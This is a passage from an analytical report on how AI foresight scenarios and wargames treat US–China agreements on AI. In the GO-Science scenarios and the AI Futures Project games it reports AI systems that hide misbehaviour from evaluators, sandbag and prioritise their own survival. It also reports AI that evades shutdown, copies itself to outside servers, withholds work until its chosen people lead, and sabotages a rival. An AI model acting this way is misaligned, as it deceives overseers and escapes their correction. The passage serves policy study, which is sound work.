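AI 2040: Plan A also recommends that the United States adopt some smaller measures as soon as possible, none of which requires China's agreement. One would limit the share of its compute that a company may use for research, for example to 20%, leaving 80% to serve customers. Others would track chips, protect whistleblowers, build up AI expertise in government, either enforce the export controls on chips or repeal them, and narrow the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they sell.

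Within weeks of publication, Kokotajlo regretted that the story contains so little domestic regulation. He now thinks America should regulate AI seriously at home and then invite China to match it. He told Lawfare that Americans want regulation whatever China does, and that China would be more likely to join a system that was already working. In the July interview, he argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which make much of their progress by following them. This is his answer to hawks in Washington, who would say that it is too risky for America to move first.

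Having America adopt rules first avoids the need to persuade both governments at once, but it weakens China's reason to sign. In *Plan A*, China wants a deal because America is extending its lead. If America slows down on its own, China gets some of what it wants without signing and can wait to see whether the American rules last. America could still threaten to repeal the rules, but the threat would be less believable if its voters had demanded them.

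## How do government and institute foresight scenarios treat international coordination?

Foresight teams first decide how well countries cooperate in each of several futures and then write stories to fit, whereas *AI 2027* and *Plan A* lead up to their treaties step by step. GO-Science has published two sets of five futures, and only one of the ten scores above the middle of its scale for cooperation. Even in that one, the firmest agreement is among allies, and many countries only partly comply with the wider rules.

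### How GO-Science built its first set

GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a paper on what the most capable AI systems might be able to do by 2030 and what could go wrong. It then published the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), and the two projects together drew on over 70 experts. Both papers are annexes to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The team worked quickly to meet the summit deadline and warns that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

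In its 2023 paper, GO-Science noted that there were no universally agreed metrics for an AI system's most dangerous characteristics. Governments that wanted a treaty to cap dangerous capabilities would first have to agree on how to measure them.

For its scenarios, GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties in five groups: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Geopolitical context covers cooperation on AI, cooperation on other problems such as climate change, the amount of conflict, and how far countries rely on global supply chains. It ranges from a world where countries share resources and align their regulations, with less conflict, to one where they withhold resources and regulate in different directions, with more conflict.

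Using a single scale that runs from tension to common rules makes it hard to represent a deal between enemies, which involves both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while still aiming missiles at each other, and both treaties in *AI 2027* are between governments that have been preparing for war.

Cooperation was high in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. To narrow down the 32, the team checked whether each pair of outcomes could plausibly occur together. Rejecting a single pair removes a quarter of the combinations. For example, ruling out high cooperation in a world where powerful AI is open to everyone would have removed eight, because the remaining three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

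The experts thought that cooperation would be difficult if access to AI was uncontrolled, and they associated high cooperation with safer systems and wider use. They associated high capability with low cooperation, because a contest to build very capable AI could turn into an arms race. The direction of some of these links is less clear. Global rules might make AI safer, as the experts suggested, but governments might also find it easier to agree on rules for AI that is already fairly safe.

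In the five futures that came out of the experts' vote, cooperation scores 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 out of 5. The scores are low partly by design. GO-Science wanted futures that officials would find difficult to handle, and it left out largely benign ones because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The low scores are therefore not a forecast that governments will fail to cooperate.

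### The five futures

In the four futures with more capable AI, governments have no binding international agreement on advanced AI by 2030, but the obstacles differ.

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, where cooperation scores 1, open-source developers combine several narrow AI systems in the late 2020s and produce agents that can plan and carry out long tasks on their own. Attackers use these agents against infrastructure and public services, and by 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing biological weapons with the same tools. The breakthroughs also give countries new cyber and military capabilities, which lead to incidents and then to conflicts between blocs, making it harder for governments to deal with the damage jointly. A treaty would be difficult to enforce because anyone can copy the software across borders. GO-Science says this future needs a global solution, although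 its experts thought cooperation would be hardest when access is open.

AI Disrupts the Workforce also scores 1, for almost the opposite reasons. Large companies keep tight control of their AI, which mostly behaves as its operators expect, and people worry less about human extinction than they did in the early 2020s. The problems are unemployment and an intense economic race between countries. Western governments have begun to bring chip production home, so the blocs depend on each other less and have less to lose from a conflict. They cooperate little on climate change or AI. GO-Science concludes that governments should set up cooperative arrangements before AI has large economic effects, presumably because countries will have more to fight over afterwards.

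In AI "Wild West", which scores 2, many companies, criminals and states run moderately capable systems. Fraud and identity theft are widespread and often committed from abroad, so most governments would gain from working together. But authoritarian states have also used domestic surveillance data to make breakthroughs, and some of the AI products they export are used for espionage and political interference. Even if the democracies agree on what to do, they still differ fundamentally from the other blocs. The authorities are also so busy with the crime wave that they struggle to reach a consensus about the longer term.

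Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge is the closest of the five to *AI 2027*. A large technology company releases a system that it calls artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system might be able to improve itself rapidly, and its evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it can detect that it is being tested. Governments and companies have said throughout the decade that they intend to collaborate, and they have made some progress on safety measures, but they cannot agree on how to make this new generation safe. People and businesses already depend on AI, so a pause would be disruptive, and some see the power of the big companies as a further barrier to global regulation. The scenario scores 2 for cooperation.

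GO-Science ends its account of this future's politics by asking policymakers how fear of a catastrophe could lead to "global action on control of advanced AI systems". This is the main question for anyone interested in a treaty, but GO-Science does not answer it in the scenario.

AI Disappoints has the highest cooperation score, 3, and a capability score of only 1. In this scenario, developers have barely got beyond the generative AI of the early 2020s, and investors are moving their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. This combination of scores fits the experts' view that very capable AI makes an arms race more likely. In this set, countries therefore cooperate most when they have the least reason to make an agreement about AI.

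### What changed in 2026

The second set of scenarios, from June 2026, uses new evidence. GO-Science separated job losses from AI adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and settled on the name "global cooperation" for the geopolitical one. Four of the new scenarios resemble earlier ones, and Augmented Growth is new.

| First set | Capability | Cooperation | Second set | Capability | Cooperation |
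|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | Take-Off | 5 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 5 |

The capability scores in the two sets are not strictly comparable, because a 1 in the second set still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. None of the four revised futures scores higher on cooperation than its predecessor, and Take-Off scores lower.

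In the scenario Augmented Growth, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee by 2030. Earlier misuse and malfunctions have alarmed governments into cooperating. Allies, including the European Union and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems. International red lines also require human involvement in most military uses of AI. But many countries comply only partly with the international rules, compliance is hard to verify, and suspicion is growing that some countries are evading the rules. Governments still fear losing a strategic advantage.

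This is the only future in the second set that explains what caused an agreement, and it does so in very little detail. Incidents frighten governments into acting, but GO-Science does not date them, describe them or say how severe they had to be. It also does not say who made the first proposal, or name China or any other rival of the United States as a party to the standards.

In other scenarios in the set, AI incidents do not lead countries to cooperate. In Open Frontier, rogue AI systems cause outages, accumulate resources and evade attempts to shut them down. By then, the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and Western rules have little effect on the makers of the leading Chinese systems. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading American system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Its operators dismiss such warnings, partly because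 they are in a race and partly because the system is good at making each incident look isolated. Governments become more reckless because even a small lead could let one country blind an adversary with cyberattacks.

In 2024, GO-Science linked high AI capability with low cooperation, through an arms race. In 2026, it kept this link but added that very capable AI "could also mobilise cooperation", as could poorly secured AI. The change is sensible, since the background evidence allows for both reactions, but it leaves open when fear would unite governments rather than divide them.

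In Slow Burn, cooperation has a middling score of 3, as in AI Disappoints, yet the United States and China continue to compete, governments use trade controls to keep AI inputs from each other, and states launch frequent cyberattacks. Good cyber defences, rather than any agreement, keep the tension from getting much worse.

The top score also represents only modest cooperation. Augmented Growth scores 5 in the main text, though the description of its chart puts it at about 4. In the first set, the top score meant shared resources, aligned regulations and less conflict. It now means that countries agree on shared standards for governing AI while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. The new definition is better in one respect, because it allows for agreement between countries that remain rivals. But a joint decision to slow AI down, as in *Plan A*, would go well beyond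 anything on the scale. GO-Science intends the two ends of the scale as the extremes of what is plausible by 2030, and *Plan A* has its deal in 2029. GO-Science apparently did not consider such a deal plausible so soon, or did not consider it at all.

GO-Science was doubtful even about standards. Its table of surprises for officials to think through gives universal support for industry safety standards as an example of an event that nobody expects. The reasons are in its review of the evidence, which describes international cooperation on AI governance as increasingly fragmented and reports that the Global Peace Index, an annual measure of conflict and security, has fallen almost every year since 2014. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit.

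The institutions behind this set overlap with those behind similar work. The references include *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a 2026 OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, and GO-Science thanks Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, among other outside experts, for reviews or advice. Agreement between the two sets is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

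### Cooperation as an input

An author who writes a single story about a treaty has to give the two sides reasons to sign, and critics can then attack those reasons, as they have with *AI 2027* and *Plan A*. A team that writes a set of foresight scenarios instead treats cooperation as a variable, assuming more of it in one scenario and less in another without asking what causes it.

GO-Science scores capability 3 in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy and describes what AI can do in almost the same words. Yet it scores cooperation 5 in one and 1 in the other. The scenarios also differ in that two American companies hold nearly the whole market in Transformation Economy, where a country's access to the best AI can depend on its political alignment. But GO-Science does not explain why dangerous incidents led to common standards in one scenario, while continued serious misuse did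 not in the other.

When GO-Science revised Knife's Edge into Take-Off, it lowered the cooperation score from 2 to 1 because the AI race was now a key theme. The lower score did not depend on any event between Washington and Beijing. Leaving such a decline unexplained would be a serious gap in a forecast, but it is normal practice in a foresight set, which is meant to give officials a sufficiently different world to think about.

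GO-Science lists 13 turning points in 2025 for the four futures with more capable AI in the first set. They include a shortage of chips, a breakthrough in the design of AI systems, persistent inflation and AI-driven medical progress. None is a summit, a negotiation or an agreement. The stories show how technology and markets change over time, but they mostly describe diplomacy only as it stands in 2030.

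In its background chapters, GO-Science suggests that cooperation on one problem can encourage cooperation on others, as after the Second World War, when countries founded the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial system and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade within a few years. It also asks whether efforts to keep the Paris climate agreement alive could encourage cooperation on AI. The post-war example fits an agreement among allies better than one between rivals, since the countries that designed those institutions had mostly just won a war together. The Paris Agreement, with 196 parties, is closer to what an AI treaty would need, but GO-Science notes that the United States left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. None of the four futures with more capable AI includes an agreement that starts this way.

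Treating cooperation as an input lets officials plan for a world with a treaty and a world without one, even if they disagree about the chances of getting one. A set of five scenarios also covers more possibilities than a story that follows a single path, which loses much of its value for planning if an early step turns out to be wrong. But the set contains no advice on negotiating, such as who might propose an agreement, what the other side would want in return or how soon the parties would have to start.

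The first set's main advice on cooperation shows the limits of the method. GO-Science calls stronger international collaboration a "low regret" action, meaning one worth taking whichever future arrives, and repeats this for each of the four futures with more capable AI. It argues that problems are harder to manage when the remedies are not global. That is plausible, but it comes from general reasoning rather than comparing the scenarios, because none of them has high cooperation. GO-Science also does not estimate what a government might have to give up, such as market access or part of a technological lead. A government that made large concessions might regret them a good deal if AI then disappointed.

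The second set has one future with high cooperation, Augmented Growth, so its outcomes can now be compared with those of the other four. It has the best security score of the five, an economic boom and stable overall unemployment. But it also has less labour displacement and a less concentrated market than Transformation Economy, and the team chose all of these settings together. The boom comes mainly from AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and shared safety standards alone would not bring that about. In its 2026 key findings, GO-Science no longer mentions collaboration as a low-regret action and says it expects global competition to continue.

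### What officials do with the scenarios

One of the three exercises GO-Science recommends is stress-testing, in which officials test a policy against all five futures to see where it fails. Suppose Britain planned to rely on foreign regulators to check the most powerful AI systems before their release. The plan might work fairly well in Augmented Growth, at least for systems from allied countries. It would do little in Open Frontier, where many of the systems come from China, or in Take-Off, where an American public-private partnership controls the best AI and gives its closest allies limited access only after several months. The officials would then know they needed a way to check systems themselves.

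A second exercise is to add a shock and see how plans hold up. For the first set, GO-Science supplied some shocks that it called wildcards, meaning outcomes that are possible by 2030 but unlikely. Both geopolitical wildcards are unpleasant. In one, economic rivalry leads countries to disregard safety, and in the other, technology companies become as influential as states. A sudden agreement between great powers would be as useful a test, because a government could easily be unprepared for one. It might have no inspectors to offer and no view on which limits it wanted. The 2026 table includes a question about universal standards, which at least raises the possibility of such an agreement.

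The exercise most relevant to treaties is backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards from 2030 to find the steps that would lead to it, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. GO-Science leaves its users to explain how an agreement would come about. Officials who wanted the standards in Augmented Growth, for instance, would have to decide whether allies should draft them before any serious incident, so that a text was ready when governments became frightened, and whether to bring in China at the start or later. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* in much the same way, and the same caution applies to any route that officials find.

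The rule against including new British policy is awkward for diplomacy, because Britain would be one of the negotiators and a future in which it brokered an agreement would break the rule. Augmented Growth arguably breaks it, since Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and must have helped establish the shared standards. The rule may be one reason the two sets contain so little diplomacy, although it allowed the American and Chinese governments, which matter most, to negotiate in every future.

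Users can also change what cooperation means. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the 2026 futures, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, to its own field. It reinterpreted global cooperation as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence Britain has over international standards. This is reasonable for a health department, and GO-Science presents the work as a model for others. But it replaces a question about relations between the great powers with one about procurement and technical rules, so a department that plans this way will not learn what to do if the United States and China reach an agreement, or try and fail.

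## Do players in AI wargames make agreements?

In a tabletop exercise, players representing different governments usually have to negotiate any agreement themselves, whereas GO-Science decides how much countries cooperate before it writes each scenario. Players of Intelligence Rising do make agreements, most readily when something frightens all of them, but they nearly always continue developing more powerful AI as well. There seems to be no published count of how many of these agreements held. In RAND's crisis exercises for American officials, players cannot reach an agreement with China because nobody represents it.

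### Bargaining and racing in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began as free-form role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 sessions over two years, each with 3 to 70 players. They played presidents, generals, company executives, academics and others, and could do almost anything they thought their character might do. A game covered between 4 and 16 years in four to eight turns. In each turn the players negotiated, acted in secret and then acted in public, after which the facilitator described how the world had changed. The facilitator also decided whether each action had worked, sometimes using a random number.

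In one game, held in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and Chinese preparations for a small city on Mars. Sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that somebody had built artificial general intelligence, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. International agreements on AI came up in the free-form games, as did secret research, espionage and new religious questions, but the games differed so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns.

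They therefore designed a stricter version for eight players. Four play the American president and secretary of defense and the Chinese president and defence minister. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet, which owns Google, and at the Chinese company Tencent. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI researchers, which the game calls "talent". Players assign talent to projects on a technology tree, where earlier inventions unlock later ones, and roll one die for each unit they assign. They can do research openly or in secret. A score called "world chaos" tracks global instability, including the side effects of AI.

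After a small number of these games, Avin and colleagues reported that cooperation on safety, with some limits on destabilising uses of AI, often seemed necessary for all the players to reach a good outcome. Agreements came more easily when players were already inclined to cooperate, or when they had started early and kept adding to what they had agreed. It also helped when players recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion or a major accident. They then sometimes forgave earlier spying, sabotage and tariffs.

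An early start and a common threat both help players reach agreements, but they are hard to combine because the threat is easiest to recognise when the dangerous system is nearly finished. Governments that wait until then will have no earlier cooperation to build on. The forgiveness in these games is encouraging, since it suggests that years of hostility need not rule out a deal in an emergency. But governments would surely find it harder to forgive the theft of real secrets than players do to forgive a simulated theft.

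In almost all the games, players also kept pursuing more advanced AI with every resource they could spare, even when they did not know what the next advance would be good for or when earlier advances had proved risky. Their agreements were therefore closer to the shared standards in GO-Science's Augmented Growth than to the slowdown in *Plan A*. The rules may partly explain this. A team can put its talent only into research or products, so a team that wanted to slow down would have to leave some of its researchers idle, whereas a real government could give them other work.

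*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a later paper by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Its recurring themes include the emergence of international agreements and challenges to their robustness. Deals are therefore a familiar part of play, but they are difficult to keep. Cybersecurity is another recurring theme, and it matters for agreements because a country could observe every limit on its own research and still catch up by stealing its rival's. Three of the four people who wrote the paper had also written the 2019 one, so they were judging a game they had helped to design. The facilitators' observations are valuable evidence, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

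TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the embargo, but the moderator decided that it made an invasion more likely. Another moderator might have had China smuggle chips or offer talks, and the same American decision would then have led to a very different game.

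### Which side has to want the deal

The AI Futures Project's four-hour exercise starts from the world of *AI 2027*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took part in one session and describes it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He writes that a dozen people sat around a conference table, with roles that included the American president, his chief of staff and a representative of the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. AI abilities advanced at the pace given in the scenario, and the players decided how their characters would respond.

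Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. He points out that a human player cannot plan as well as a superintelligence could. This probably makes the AI in the game less dangerous than a real superintelligence would be, although another player suspected that the AI systems in these exercises are more persuasive than real ones will be.

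The dice are useful for studying agreements. Someone writing a scenario knows whether its AI can be trusted, but in at least one session the human players did not. The American AI in that game was well-intentioned, but whenever the Western players tried to get it to show what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). They were horrified and thought it was misaligned. After the game, the person who had played the AI explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition. In another session, the American AI refused to help build more capable systems until the companies put people it trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. Both games had a slowdown of sorts, which came from the AI rather than a treaty.

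The exercise also has versions with different premises, and one player compared the results of the two they had played. In the first, which resembled *Plan A*, the American government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

In the second version, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the other parties behaved roughly as the players thought they would in reality. This time the AI systems won easily.

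The player explains that America's alternative to a deal was to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China was happy with almost any terms that gave it a share of the future when America proposed the deal, but when China proposed it, it had nothing to offer America, which was ahead and did not fear a takeover. Brazil and other economic partners would not support the Chinese proposal because they were afraid to oppose America.

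Two games are weak evidence for any general rule. The AI's goals were drawn at random, so they may have differed between the games. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and the second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. The contrast still fits *AI 2027*, where China's offers fail in both endings. However, the game is based on that story's large American advantage in compute, which left China little to bargain with.

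In the Optimal China game, the American companies' safety tests failed to detect that their AI was seeking power. The tests looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway because it observed some ethical limits. The American team therefore lacked the evidence most likely to make it take the Chinese proposal seriously.

Conventional missile strikes also destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's compute. This immediately made Taiwan more important, because most new chips come from there. As an invented example, if the world had 100 units of compute and Taiwan produced 3 more each month, destroying 70 units would raise a month of Taiwanese production from 3% of the world's stock to 10%. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of such strikes would discourage a race, but carrying them out could give both countries a stronger reason to fight over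 Taiwan.

The AI Futures Project offers to run the exercise for outside groups or let them run it themselves. It does not seem to have published how often players reached a deal, who proposed it or whether it lasted, though it has held enough sessions to do so.

### One crisis, turn by turn

RAND's exercises cover a shorter period and a narrower question, which is what senior American officials would advise the president to do in the first days of an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the same crisis, held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

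In the first turn, the committee meets after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

After an expert briefed them, the players argued about who was responsible for the attack, because their advice depended on it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI could spread. America could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan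 and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

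In all four runs, the players now looked for ways to strike back, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also agreed in every run that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before this kind of emergency, so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger. At the end, the facilitator asked them to look back at the advice they had given in the first turn.

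The players could not find out how Beijing would have replied. A Chinese team might have suspected a trick, as the Chinese delegation does at the summit in *AI 2027*, or it might have asked for an end to export controls in return. The exercise is therefore evidence about what American officials would want from China, but not about what China would agree to.

The cooperation they wanted was also limited to the help they needed from China against one group of AI agents. In every run, at least some players also wanted a plan for developing and deploying more AI quickly, because they expected to need it for cyberdefence. Like the players of Intelligence Rising, they responded to dangerous AI partly by building more AI. They also asked for ways to deter China and other countries from taking advantage of the crisis, so Chinese leaders could have received a request for help and a military warning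 within days of each other.

In one run, players pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An ordinary phone line to Beijing might be useless, and neither side could be sure that a message came from the other. A back channel for this emergency would need its own secure equipment, which is another reason to set it up early.

All four groups wanted to work with China, which is probably not a coincidence. If only half of all such groups would want to, the chance that all four did would be about 6%. But Smith and colleagues deliberately built the crisis around a loss of control, and every group had just been told as fact that an AI with no government behind it was attacking everyone. In a real crisis, some officials would doubt that finding and suspect China of having released the agents. They would then want to respond very differently,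 as the first turn shows.

### Other crises and other players

The Robot Insurgency is one of many such games. Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 runs of nine AI crises within a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND has published the results one scenario at a time, but Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across scenarios. That many runs should be enough to show whether players turn to Beijing in other kinds of crisis or only when an AI is the enemy.

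The crises are all presented from an American point of view. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), for example, the players again respond to an acute crisis for American national or economic security. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the issues players raised pointed to a need for proliferation monitoring, better biological surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. A nonproliferation regime would need much the same capabilities, but a government can also acquire them without an agreement and might see them as a substitute for one.

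European officials have played a version of the same exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the crisis, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed advanced AI, for large-scale cyberattacks. A slowdown agreed between Washington and Beijing would do little about a system that criminals were already using, though rules against the spread of dangerous AI might do more if governments had adopted them in time.

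The problem of finding the culprit also appears in an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *Responding to the Unknown*, its report on the exercise, the players begin with ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. They then learn of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that the company has discovered artificial general intelligence. An accident would give officials a reason to warn other governments, but if the evidence also pointed to sabotage by one of those governments, they might well keep quiet until they knew more.

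### Who plays, and who decides what happens

RAND recruited more experienced players than most games can. Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and seven of those 17 had served as principals. But analysts filled the other 33, and in one run they made up 11 of the 12 players, nine of them junior. RAND also asked players only to represent the interests of the office they were playing, not to imitate anyone who had held it. This is a reasonable way to learn what a department would worry about, but not what a particular president would decide.

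Players representing China have a harder task. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but few knew what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory does all day. Western players are unlikely to know more about a Chinese defence minister. If they give him the motives of his American counterpart, they may reach a deal that suits both sides for reasons that have nothing to do with China. They could also play him as more hostile than he is, which would make deals look harder to reach than they are.

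The organisers have at least as much influence as the players. Avin and colleagues admit that the results of the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how AI and politics work. They tried to keep these beliefs sound by following the research, and after each game they revealed what had been secret and asked the players which decisions they disputed. Military wargames have the same weakness. In Millennium Challenge, a huge American exercise in 2002, the commander of the enemy force sank much of the American fleet, and the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do.

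Of the choices organisers make, the speed of AI progress probably matters most to whether players reach an agreement. A treaty needs time for talks and inspections, and a game in which superintelligence is nine months away leaves little for either. Avin and colleagues concede that the fast progress in their games is "in no way certain". They defend the choice by arguing that role-play works best for large and uncertain changes, that a fast pace makes the game more engaging, and that leaders will most need preparation if the changes do come within decades. These are good reasons to train people in a fast world, but players' failure to reach a treaty in such a game doesn't show that they would also have failed with ten more years.

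Players also know when the game will end. In a game with eight turns, a team can wait until the last one to cheat, when nobody has a turn left to punish it. Rivals who foresee this have less reason to keep the deal in the seventh turn, and the same reasoning extends to earlier turns. Governments rarely know which year will be their last chance to cheat, so they have more reason to protect their reputation. An intelligence explosion might change that, because a country that won decisively would not have to fear later punishment. The artificial ending therefore makes the game more realistic on Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence, but makes deals look more fragile than they are on Fearon's view, in which nuclear retaliation remains possible.

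Other features of the games probably make cooperation look too easy. Players can't lose an election for making a concession. People who choose to play a game about AI risk are also likely to be more worried about AI than the average minister, and Avin and colleagues found that agreement depended partly on how cooperative the players were to begin with. It is hard to tell whether the games overstate or understate the chance of cooperation overall, so raising or lowering the odds of a treaty to correct for these distortions would be guesswork.

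### Do role-plays predict decisions?

There is some evidence that role-play can help predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by the forecasting researchers Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict what the parties to a conflict would decide. Experts and novices alike did badly when they only imagined themselves in the parties' positions. When people took the roles of the parties and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the actual ones much more often. Role-play probably helps because it shows how people with different aims react to each other, which one person cannot work out alone.

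This finding favors games over the written scenarios. It supports RAND's exercises less, because their players all belong to one government and only imagine how China would respond. The conflicts in the research had also already ended in decisions that the researchers could compare with the role-plays. The parties and their aims were presumably clear enough to describe. No government has yet decided whether to sign an AI treaty, and it is not clear what the parties would want when they had to choose. The finding is a reason to take AI games seriously, but only a weak reason to trust any particular result.

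Other work that Avin and colleagues review suggests that roles affect people's judgement. Babcock and colleagues found that role-players interpreted the same briefing differently depending on their side, and Cyert, March and Starbuck found that people in different roles made different forecasts from the same data. A Westerner playing a Chinese leader may therefore see the Chinese case better than if they had only read about it. That makes the problem of Westerners playing China somewhat less serious, though players can be biased towards their side without knowing much about it.

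Designers can also defend the strange results. Avin and colleagues advise players to be realistic but not too conservative, so that about one in ten of their actions is something they think the real actor would have only a 10% chance of doing. This is sensible, since real leaders also surprise people. They cite DeWeerd, who found that readers reject forecasts that differ from their own but accept the same events once they have happened. A game in which the United States and China suddenly agree to stop training new AI systems may therefore be useful to diplomats even if it looks silly.

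The same advice makes a single game hard to interpret. If eight players take ten actions each, about eight of the 80 will be long shots, and eight different long shots would produce a different story. One game therefore shows one of many possible courses of events, and not necessarily the most likely one. Many games would be more informative, but only if someone counted the results.

Smith and colleagues do not claim to predict anything. They use games because researchers do not yet know which factors matter in an AI crisis, and players' arguments can reveal them. They also expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly in response to crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. If so, it is useful to learn in 2025 that officials will want a direct line to Beijing and a quick way to identify an attacker, even if the game's robot attack on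 Los Angeles never happens, because both take time to build. RAND plans to run the crisis again with changes, such as letting players trace the attack quickly. That would test whether players decide to work with China sooner when they learn earlier who was responsible.

Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project could learn more from the games they already run by recording who proposed each agreement, in which turn, on what terms and whether it held. If, for example, deals had held in 13 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising (30%), sampling error would put the underlying rate between about 16% and 44%. That rate would apply only to these players under these rules, and would not predict what the US and Chinese governments would do. But the designers could then run games for similar players with slower AI progress, a smaller US lead or a China team with experience of the Chinese government,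 and see whether the rate changed.

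## What brings rival powers to negotiate in these accounts, and how plausible is it?

Players in the wargames make deals most readily when something frightens all of them. The written scenarios also give governments other reasons to negotiate, often several at once, as in *Plan A*. Each reason leads to talks only if some other condition holds, which the writers often leave unstated.

| What brings them to talk | Where it appears | What else has to be true |
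|---|---|---|
| A warning shot, meaning an AI incident that alarms governments while they can still act | *Plan A*, GO-Science's Augmented Growth, Intelligence Rising, RAND's Robot Insurgency | Both governments see a shared danger, and neither sees a reason to go faster |
| The weaker side's fear of losing for good | China's offers in AI 2027, *Plan A* | The weaker side thinks it cannot catch up, and it has something the stronger side wants |
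| The threat of war | The slowdown ending of AI 2027, the sabotage theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Neither side thinks that striking first is safer, and there is time to negotiate |
| Public opinion and elections | *Plan A*, both endings of AI 2027 | Voters want a deal with the rival as well as rules at home |
| A decisive lead | *Situational Awareness* | The loser believes the winner's promises and does not attack first |
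| Persuasive advice from AI systems | Both endings of AI 2027 | Leaders follow the advice, and the AI systems give it honestly |
| Verification that is ready to use | *Plan A* | Distrust was the obstacle, and neither side would rather win |

Most of these conditions can be tested against Cold War history and the events of 2026. That year, AI agents attacked a real company, and the American and Chinese presidents had met three times by November.

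### What a frightening incident leads to

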